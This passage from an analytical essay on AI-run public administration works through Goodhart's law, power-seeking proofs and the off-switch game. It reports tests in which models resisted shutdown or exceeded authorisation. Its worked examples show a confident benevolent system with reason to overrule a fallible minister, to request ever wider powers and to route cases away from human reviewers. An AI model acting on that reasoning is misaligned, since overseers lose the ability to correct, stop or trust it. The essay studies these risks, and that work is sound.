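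Suppose the planner measures only speed and accuracy. At the equal split, its score is 2 × √30, or 11.0. It can raise the score by moving money from fair hearing to speed and accuracy, and it has a reason to continue until fair hearing has none. With 45 million each on speed and accuracy, the score is 13.4. Welfare is also 13.4, down from 16.4 at the equal split. The planner can therefore report a 22 percent improvement even though welfare has fallen by 18 percent.

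The same planner would at first have helped a service that spent too much on hearings:

| Spending on speed and on accuracy (each) | Spending on fair hearing | Planner's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 45 | 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The score and welfare rise together until spending is equal, so a ministry that tested the planner in its early years would have good evidence that the measure worked. After that, welfare starts to fall while the score keeps rising, so the ministry could not detect the fall from the score alone.

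This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) quotes its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### When an incomplete measure must fail

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this has to happen. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine changes the world on that person's behalf. They assume the following:

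- More of any attribute is always better for the person.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- The machine's measure leaves out at least one attribute.
- The machine keeps going until its score is as high as resources allow.
- Changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns can produce this condition.

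They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could give up a little more of it in exchange for something it measures. They also prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, welfare can end up below any given level. This holds whichever attributes the measure includes and however the machine pursues it.

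In the budget example, spending on fair hearing does fall to its minimum, but it can't go below zero, so the damage stops at 18 percent. How much a real service could lose depends on how bad the neglected part can get. A rude letter does limited harm, but a false debt like those in the Dutch childcare affair can ruin a family.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the measure leaves something out completely. If the planner includes fair hearing but gives it only half its true weight, it will choose 40, 40 and 10, and welfare will be 15.8, less than 4 percent below the best possible. A planner with a rough idea of everything that matters could therefore do much better than one with precise figures for two-thirds of it. The 2020 review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world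 settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. First, the machine could leave the omitted attributes as they are. A planner that started from the equal split and had to keep fair hearing at 30 could not harm it, but somebody would first have to know that fair hearing needed protection. Second, people could update the measure regularly so that it always covers what matters most then. In the table, speed and accuracy are the right things to measure until spending is equal, and then somebody has to change the measure or stop the planner. This remedy works only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if people remain able to adjust its measure.

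### Why a more capable planner can do worse

An error in the measure can mislead a planner even if the measure leaves nothing out. Suppose the system estimates how much good each of 10,000 possible budgets would do and picks the one with the highest estimate. That budget may be excellent, or the system may have badly overestimated it. The more budgets the system compares, the more likely it is that at least one estimate has a very large error.

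*Take Goodhart Seriously* finds that searching harder for good plans continues to help if exceptionally good plans are more common than exceptionally large errors. If large errors are more common, searching harder makes the search useless and can then make it harmful. The proofs cover only certain families of probability distributions, but they suggest that a planner should be most careful with unfamiliar policies, where its estimates are most likely to be badly wrong.

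Pan et al. (2021), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested AI agents of different ability that learned from flawed measures. The more capable agents typically scored higher on those measures but did worse at what the researchers wanted. Performance on the intended goal sometimes dropped sharply once ability passed a threshold, so a successful pilot with one model may be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

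The flaw in the measure can be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate stage, and the best policy under that reward is to stay there and rarely reach the real goal. A benefits system that earned a little credit for complete records might keep asking claimants for documents after it had enough to pay them.

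*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable idealised agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless people specify the proxy in an astronomical amount of detail. It also proves that, with even a modest amount of detail, some proxy exists that would let a sufficiently limited agent improve on the present. A ministry may therefore be able to use an imperfect measure safely if it restricts what the planner can do. These proofs concern agents that maximise a single number. A language model that follows a minister's written instructions may not behave like such an agent, but a ministry pushes it in that direction if it keeps whichever version best meets its targets.

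### What a planner can know

Long before anyone could ask a machine to plan, economists argued about whether a planner could know enough. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with sufficient information could direct a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that nobody could bring the information together. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a lorry will come back half empty, and people often can't put what they know into words. Market prices let them act on it without reporting it to anyone. Hayek's argument also covered what people want, which he describes in a passage in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* as "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know."

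Modern data weaken part of this argument. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, raises the possibility that AI has changed the situation even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop this idea in a formal model of a business with a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers' knowledge cannot be passed on, the business does better when they control the shops and equipment that depend on it. If AI can turn that knowledge into data, headquarters can use it too, and the benefits of coordination may favour central control.

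In the model, central control is certainly better if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could achieve alone. If she could achieve a fifth of it alone, central control would certainly be better once joint direction made her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, whose headquarters can learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper once knew about local tastes.

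Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, replies that AI can process information but cannot obtain knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular situation. On this view, a planner can't find out what someone would have paid for a product she was never offered. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, adds that people may not report truthfully to a planner and may learn to game its measures, and that someone still has to choose the planner's objective.

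Davidson's argument is weaker for a benefits office than for a market, because a benefits office has no prices to begin with. But a claimant may prefer a correct decision next month to a doubtful one today, and her file won't show this unless someone has given her the choice. With better data, a planner can therefore deal more fully with Hayek's point about half-empty lorries than with his point about people's ends.

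The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that a state cannot take in everything its citizens know and want, so it creates standard categories and measures. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) explains that these hide some information and make the rest *legible* to the state, meaning that the state can record and process it. The state may then rearrange the world to suit its categories. In one of Scott's examples, German foresters who wanted a predictable supply of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later generations did badly because the foresters had removed much of what had kept the soil healthy.

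Language models could reduce this problem because they can read what people write in their own words. An old benefits form might offer a carer a box to tick, whereas an AI administrator could read her four-page letter about her daily life. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes using language models in this way to make cultural context legible on a large scale.

*Metis AI* (2026) borrows Scott's word for practical knowledge, *metis*, and accepts that AI can absorb much of it, such as how a particular computer system behaves under strain. It argues that judgements about values are different, because the people with a stake in a case have to work out together what fairness requires. A model might predict quite accurately what they would agree on, but the prediction would not give them the chance to change one another's minds. Applicants might also learn what the model favours and write their later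 letters to match.

Scott thought the great disasters of state planning required simplification, a state willing to force its plan through, and a society too weak to resist. People who can object may get a bad category changed, so it matters whether an AI administrator affects their ability to object.

### When the planner influences its own evidence

An administrator can learn from complaints, appeals, surveys and the choices people make. But it also writes the letters that explain its refusals, designs the complaint form and decides what happens to people who don't choose an option. It can therefore influence the citizens who are supposed to judge its work, just as it can influence officials through the options it gives them.

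A planner can shape the evidence without any plan to manipulate people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it predicts better or because its readers become easier to predict. The simulated readers grew more interested in whatever topic the program put first, and those who disliked its choices used it less.

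The researchers then trained 20 copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection produced accurate programs sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The result shows that selecting for a good score can favour programs that change people, even if nobody has altered the scoring rule. Moving the copies between separate groups of users prevented this in simpler tests but did not work well in the news simulation. The simulation can't show how strongly real readers respond, because the researchers built the influence into it.

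A ministry could run much the same process by accident. Suppose it tries 20 versions of its refusal letter and every quarter replaces the four that attract the most complaints with copies of the four that attract the fewest. Of every 1,000 people it refuses, 200 should have received the benefit. When the letter sets out the calculation, 100 of those 200 notice the mistake, complain and get their money. Only 20 complain when they get a shorter, warmer letter that leaves out the calculation, so the ministry keeps that version.

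The system is making as many mistakes as before, but 180 people now go without money they should have received, up from 100. Complaints have still fallen by 80 percent, and people may well rate the new letter more highly, partly because they have lost the information they needed to object. If the planner uses complaints to estimate its error rate, it will conclude that the service has improved enormously.

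### Which preferences should count

A planner should not simply try to satisfy people's preferences and treat any change in them as legitimate, because its best strategy may then be to change the preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the way a person judges outcomes can change, including through the AI's actions. In one example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates this at −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round, its best policy over three or more rounds is to convert him.

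The planner could serve only the preferences Bob had at the beginning. That would protect him in this example, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the planner would try to keep him one even if he later changed his mind. Similarly, a budget planner that learned its priorities from a 2026 survey could hold a country to them long after its citizens had come to care more about fair hearings. If only Bob's final opinion counted, the planner would have even more freedom to shape it.

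Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or makes the AI so cautious that it may do almost nothing. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except leaving him alone. An AI administrator usually can't leave people alone, because it has to send some letter and set some default, and there may be no neutral choice to compare these with. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

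Conversations with a chatbot give some evidence that people can approve of help that leaves them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that they could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms were rated positively more often than average.

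The ratings were lower where people seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. They remained above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because those people had not noticed that the beliefs were false. A ministry can't use the study to estimate how large the effect would be in its own work, because only some users leave ratings and a personal conversation with a chatbot differs from a benefit claim. The study is still a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that people have understood a decision and could challenge it.

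Influence can also be spread over a population. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what their feeds showed shifted the emotions they expressed, though the effect on each person was very small. Any one letter from an AI administrator might also have only a slight influence, but the AI would write to millions of people for years and could learn which wording worked.

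### Don't elected governments do the same?

Even without AI, elected governments choose proxy measures and try to influence opinion. When England's health service set a four-hour target for treatment in emergency departments, some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. Governments also advertise their achievements and choose which figures to publish. If these faults made rule by an AI administrator unacceptable, they would seem to count against ordinary government too.

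AI could also make the problem worse with elected politicians. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite can choose to change public opinion instead of treating it as a fixed limit. The paper then adds a rival elite with opposite aims. The rival also has reasons to manipulate voters, so competition doesn't guarantee that voters will form their opinions freely.

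Competition gives opposition parties a reason to look for what the government's measure has left out. Suppose the invented country spends nothing on fair hearings, and an opposition party wins an election by promising to spend 10 million on them. The budget moves from 45, 45 and 0 to 40, 40 and 10, and welfare rises from 13.4 to 15.8. The party recovers about four-fifths of the welfare lost by neglecting hearings, without knowing the ideal budget, because even a little money does a lot of good where none was spent before.

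Elections also let people object to things that no survey or complaint form covers. A voter can reject a government because of how an office treated her mother, even if every published measure has improved. When a government loses, its successor can choose different measures, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy requires.

But elections correct mistakes slowly and crudely. Robodebt outlasted national elections in 2016 and 2019, both won by the government, and ended only under pressure from the court challenge. People who receive false debts are a small share of the electorate, and other voters may know little about the debts or care more about other issues.

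The objection is therefore right that an AI administrator would not be the only kind prone to these faults. But an elected government has rivals who can collect their own evidence and gain from using it. In the invented country, elections continue, but an opposition that gets all its figures on the benefits service from the AI system may spend the campaign arguing about speed and accuracy. To find out whether claimants got fair hearings, it would need someone outside the system to contact people whose claims the system had refused.

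## Why a well-meaning system might extend its authority and resist correction

A planner with poor evidence can ask for better evidence. The AI system in the invented country would have good reasons to ask, and each new source of information would show it something else it could improve with more authority.

### A run of reasonable requests

The system gets 200 benefit cases wrong every day. Suppose it studies the mistakes that reviewers and tribunals have found, and estimates that outdated income information causes 90 of the 200. It asks for access to tax records. The ministry agrees, and daily errors fall to 170.

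Tax records contain only annual totals, which proved misleading in Robodebt, so the system requests payroll data, which employers would send each time they pay their staff. With this data, errors fall to 120.

The payroll data also show about 400 claimants a month starting jobs that end their entitlement. The next payment usually goes out before an official can stop it, and the claimant then owes the state money. The system asks for the power to freeze a payment for three days while someone checks. In 20 of the 400 cases the employer's data are wrong, and a person who still qualifies may be late with the rent, but the other 380 avoid a debt, so a careful minister could well agree.

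Later, auditors want to suspend the system for two weeks to examine it. At 10,000 cases a day, ten working days would leave 100,000 people waiting for a decision. The system advises the ministry to put the audit off until spring, when fewer people apply.

The system has told the truth each time, and each request would help people. But it can now see what almost every employee in the country earns, stop the income of anyone on benefits, and influence when auditors examine it. Parliament might have refused a single bill that proposed all this. Officials who assess each request separately can also miss what the powers do together. Four powers form six pairs and ten powers form 45, so the tenth request needs much more scrutiny than the first, although it may look just as modest.

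Human agencies also ask for more data and wider powers, and a system that asks openly and accepts a refusal is behaving as it should. One problem is that the ministry relies on the system's own estimates to judge its requests. Another arises if the system has a reason not to accept a refusal.

### The instrumental argument

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final aims would find many of the same intermediate aims useful. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be one of them, since an agent that no longer exists can't achieve its aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later list also includes preserving one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. An agent could pursue these intermediate aims without a survival instinct or a taste for power. For example, a robot that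 only has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from doing so.

An AI that administers for the public good never finishes its task, unlike a robot that only has to deliver coffee, because there are always more errors to correct and another budget to plan. More data, more powers and continued operation would nearly always help it do this work.

"The Evitable Conflict", a story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), contains an early version of the argument. Four regional Machines manage the world economy, and war and serious poverty have ended. Then a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, a mercury mine in Spain produces too little, and a steel company produces too much. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices that people involved in these small failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects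 them of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, thinks instead that the Machines are causing the failures themselves so that their opponents lose influence. In her view, they have concluded that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them, so they are "quietly taking care of the only elements left that threaten them" (quoted in LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict*). They harm only a few people, and only slightly, and they keep this secret because people would be upset to learn of it.

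The engineer in charge of the canal says the Machine gave him a different answer the first time he asked. When officials run his data again, the result contradicts his account, so they conclude that he made a mistake and offer him a lower post. The only evidence that could clear him comes from the Machine he is accusing. Each regional leader has an ordinary explanation for the trouble in their own region, and one tells Byerley that the Machine is just a labour-saving device they could do without.

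The story shows that this behaviour is compatible with good intentions if the Machines believe the public needs them and don't count the public's freedom to dismiss them as part of its good. As fiction, it cannot show that real systems would behave this way.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the instrumental argument into mathematics. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Their measure of the agent's power in a state *s* is:

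POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could collect by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards. R(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over many possible reward functions, each representing a different aim, so power is the ability to achieve a wide range of aims.

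Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The main result is about what agents will do. Suppose a system can end up in one of four lasting situations, either off or running the benefits service under one of three budgets. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these situations in 24 ways, and being off has the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the best course is to avoid shutdown. The proof uses a similar reordering, in which exchanging two rewards turns any aim that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. Aims that favour shutdown therefore can't be in the majority.

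The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent always knows which state it is in, and there are finitely many states.
- It acts optimally, which means that it never misses the best available course.
- For the result on shutdown, it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Shutdown is permanent, and the agent could otherwise reach other situations that last. A pause for repairs doesn't count.
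- "Most aims" means most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states, with every way counted equally.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed minimum share in a small example from half to three quarters. It also extends the argument to agents that don't act optimally, if changing their target can easily redirect their behaviour. As the number of lasting alternatives to shutdown grows, the share that favours shutdown can become tiny.

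The last condition matters most for an AI administrator, because nobody would choose its aim by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether a benevolent system would resist shutdown depends on what its idea of the public good includes, and we can't determine that from the theorem. If the system compares outcomes only by the quality of the benefits service, it will rank being off very low, because the 1,000 officers who used to decide the cases now work elsewhere. A system that also gave weight to the voters' wish to end the arrangement might rank being off first.

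### Objections to the argument

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather spend his time on other things and would probably fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what it would have to give up, what risks it would run, and what else it could do. For example, a robot that has to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by acquiring resources first.

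Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, including desires about how it gets its results. Whatever two options the agent has in a single decision, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He does find three biases when there are more options or a series of decisions, the first of which relies on a stronger assumption about the draw:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
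- It is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, at least in many simple decisions.
- It is more likely to choose actions that allow further choices later.

A game with five prizes illustrates the last bias. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It takes the first prize only if it wants that one more than any of the other four. If its desires are random, it will wait on the first day four times out of five.

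Gallow warns that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. An agent with random desires that commits to a plan in advance will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. He concludes that the biases he identifies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a machine superintelligence would by default cause an existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point by analogy to states, which seek power without destroying every rival. They consider it an open question exactly how strong instrumental convergence arguments are.

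These objections weaken Bostrom's argument more than the argument about an AI administrator. An administrator could escape accountability without killing anyone, so a much weaker tendency would be enough. Its aim is also not random, since its designers want it to improve public services, and payroll data would help it do that. Gallow's point about the effort involved still applies, but it may favour expansion. Becoming a billionaire takes years of effort, whereas a system that already writes thousands of letters a day can draft a request for more data with almost none.

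His second bias is the most relevant to correction. He accepts that an agent that tends to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the idea that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. One might reply that the agent decides whether to permit the change while it still has the old goal. A system that cares about quick decisions can foresee that retraining would make it accept longer queues, which are bad by its present standards.

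An online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* considers an agent that believes a certain outcome is wrong, and so has a reason not to become something that would bring it about. The reply there is that defenders of instrumental convergence can't rely on this, because their thesis is supposed to hold whether or not the agent has moral beliefs. But a benevolent administrator has something like moral beliefs, or at least acts as if it does, so its good intentions could give it an additional reason to resist retraining.

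Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. The argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper examines whether existing accounts can support it. Even in the benefits office, access to payroll data makes both correct decisions and a serious leak of private information more likely. Whether that access promotes good service depends on how one weighs a small chance of great harm.

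#### Are trained models like this at all?

Language models may not resemble the agents in any of these proofs. They learn by predicting text and then from feedback, and nobody has shown that they consistently pursue a single aim. Gallow notes that most technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and that a system trained for a task might want only to do that task. Turner and colleagues say that even superhuman learned systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

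They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned behaviour, because their field works to bring it closer to the optimum. That is a conjecture, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Even if it is wrong, the run of requests in the invented country could still happen, because the system needs no lasting desire for power. It only has to answer truthfully when a manager asks what would reduce errors. A ministry that keeps whichever version produces the best figures will also tend to favour versions that ask for more and use what they get.

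So the requests are easy to explain even if the instrumental argument fails for trained models. Resistance to correction is harder to explain unless the system has something like an aim. A simple game shows when an agent with a benevolent aim would have a reason to resist.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only aim is to do what is good for a particular person. The robot doesn't know exactly what that is, and the person can't write it down completely. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person choose between allowing it and switching the robot off.

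Suppose the system in the invented country, which a minister oversees, plans to merge two housing benefits. It estimates that the merger has a 0.8 probability of doing good worth 10 and a 0.2 probability of doing harm worth 20. Leaving the benefits as they are is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Deferring to a minister who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she allows the merger when it is good and stops it when it is harmful.

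The minister's decision gives the system information it lacks, so a benevolent system should leave it to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses correctly whether to switch a robot off, the robot never does better by disabling the switch, and it does strictly worse if it is uncertain whether its action is good or bad. The reasoning fails if the robot treats the person's decision as a random event unrelated to whether the action is good.

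Now suppose the minister chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the merger is good or bad. Some good mergers fail and some harmful ones go ahead, so deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. The system should therefore defer even to a rather poor minister, as long as it is only 80 percent sure. As it becomes more confident, the minister has to be much better:

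| System's confidence that the merger is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect minister | Deferring is better if the minister's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Suppose the minister makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases, like an experienced officer in the invented country. The system should then defer to her when it is 90 percent sure that the merger is beneficial, and overrule her when it is 98 percent sure. At 98 percent, it has a reason to overrule her even after she has refused. Her refusal should reduce its confidence to about 84 percent, but she is still more likely to be mistaken than the merger is to be harmful. Going ahead would be worth about 5.3, while stopping would be worth nothing.

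A confident system's benevolence gives it a reason to overrule fallible people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a small child to preschool, which nobody thinks the child should be able to switch off. An AI administrator much better informed than any minister might come to see ministers as similarly unfit to switch it off.

The overseer in the paper's own analysis makes more forgivable mistakes, which become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose the minister wrongly blocks 12 percent of good mergers worth 10 but wrongly permits only 2 percent of harmful ones that would cost 20. Those rates fit the paper's formula for a moderately unreliable person. For the system that is 80 percent sure, deferring is then worth about 7.0, well above the 4 from acting alone. For the system that is 98 percent sure, deferring is worth 8.6, still below the 9.4 from acting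 alone. The minister is good at stopping harm, but this system expects so little harm that, by its estimate, the value lost when she blocks good mergers exceeds the harm she prevents.

The robot in the game could bypass the person by disabling a switch, but an AI administrator could bypass people much less dramatically. The invented country's system decides which benefit cases are unusual enough to send to the human team. If it classified a doubtful group of cases as routine, the team would not see them and so could not object.

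#### When the confidence is mistaken

The calculation uses the system's confidence, which may be too high. Suppose it is 98 percent sure that each merger is good, but only 80 percent of them are. It acts at once and achieves 4 on average. Deferring to a minister who errs in 10 percent of cases would have achieved 6.8 on average. The system gives up more than a third of the available good, even though each decision is right by its own estimate.

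An AI administrator could easily become overconfident, because it influences the evidence about its own performance. For example, if its refusal letters discouraged complaints, it would see less evidence of its mistakes and so have a stronger reason to overrule anyone who claimed that something was wrong.

A ministry could try to make the system less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off. A robot that is too certain, and correctly predicts that people will be unreliable, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. This would be a problem in budget planning, where the system may compare thousands of options. A ministry under pressure to save time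 would be tempted to choose the more certain version.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, the minister matters only as a source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if another source is available, the robot may have a reason to disable its off switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself. A system with tax records, payroll data and surveys has several such sources, so the requests that made it more useful could also reduce its need for the minister.

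The model also assumes that there is a correct answer and that anyone who chooses otherwise has made an error. In politics, that person may simply have different priorities. Suppose the system favors the merger because it would speed up decisions, and the minister stops it because claimants would find it harder to dispute a refusal. The system might count this as a mistake. After a hundred such cases, it would estimate that she is often wrong and would have a reason to overrule her, based only on her having disagreed with it.

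*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person telling a robot about her wishes and finds that she has no incentive to lie. This is plausible when the robot serves one person. An AI administrator serves millions of people with conflicting interests. For example, a landlords' association and a tenants' union would both have reasons to mislead it about housing benefits. It would be right to doubt some of what it heard, but this habit could lead it to discount a sincere objection too.

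Most importantly, people may value control for its own sake. Many would want elected representatives to make certain decisions even if a machine would make them slightly better. When the system is 98 percent sure and the minister errs in 10 percent of cases, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 8.78. If the system also counts human control as worth 1, the value of deferring rises to 9.78, so the system defers.

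However, a fixed allowance fails when the stakes are high. If every gain and loss is ten times as large, deferring is worth 87.8, or 88.8 with the allowance, while acting is worth 94. The system would respect the minister's wishes about small reforms and overrule her on large ones, which are probably the decisions people most want to keep for themselves. Some designs for corrigibility avoid this by requiring the system to accept correction regardless of the benefits of resisting it.

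The game also leaves out reasons for a purely calculating system to be cautious. It contains a single decision, so the system never faces the consequences of defying the minister. In a real government, officials who caught the system defying a minister would trust it less and might replace it. A system that planned ahead would probably accept many refusals to avoid this, but it would have less reason to do so as the government became less able to replace it.

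### Tests on current systems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let people stop them. It gave the models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown and kept working, in one case in up to 97 percent of runs. Some did so despite instructions not to interfere.

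Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by two conflicting instructions, one to complete the problems and another to permit the shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This suggests that the original behaviour came largely from ambiguous instructions and that the models had no general drive to survive. In Palisade's further tests, clear wording also made a large difference, but some models still resisted. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to permit shutdown when it was in the operator's standing instructions than when it was in the user's request.

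Even if ambiguity explains the resistance, a ministry would still have a problem, because its instructions to an AI administrator would often conflict. A statute might require the AI to pay every claimant by Friday, and an auditor might ask it to stop on Thursday. A written rule that the auditor takes priority would solve this case, but somebody would have to foresee the others. The ministry would also normally put such rules in the AI's standing instructions, a placement Palisade found less effective.

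In a more recent case, the AI company OpenAI in September 2026 shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, or used external tools when this was unsafe.

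The same model had also improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain thinks it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the overreach, so it is too early to say that persistence produced it. But a ministry would also want its AI administrator to be persistent, and such an administrator can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle to getting a family its money.

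The press accounts give no figures for how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, but they do for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute tested that model in simulated cybersecurity work before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it was explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope and then went ahead, on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

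The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and signs that it was in a simulation may have affected the model's behaviour. The 29 percent rate also comes from one kind of technical work, so it is not an estimate of how often a benefits system would exceed its authority. The model's reasons are more relevant than the rate. A well-meaning administrator that wanted to freeze a payment without permission would probably also reason that the freeze was harmless, or that no rule prohibited it.

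People can detect such behaviour and still be unable to stop it quickly. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In that time, the invented country's system would decide more than 3,000 benefit cases if it worked an eight-hour day.

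None of these experiments tested a system that was trying to serve the public. The models had narrow tasks, such as solving a set of problems, and exceeded their limits to complete them. They did not ask for wider powers or try to keep them from one task to the next, so the tests are weak evidence that an administrator would build up authority over years. They are better evidence that a system with harmless aims may exceed its limits. No one had given the models in the shutdown tests a harmful aim, but some still kept working when they should have let the computer shut down.

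OpenAI could hold GPT-6.1 Astra back because no customers depended on it yet. If the invented country found the same fault in a system already deciding 10,000 cases a day, the minister would have to find someone else to decide those cases before withdrawing the system.

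## Why delegation becomes hard to undo

Finding people to take over the 10,000 daily cases would be difficult even if the AI system obeyed an order from Parliament to stop and handed over every file.

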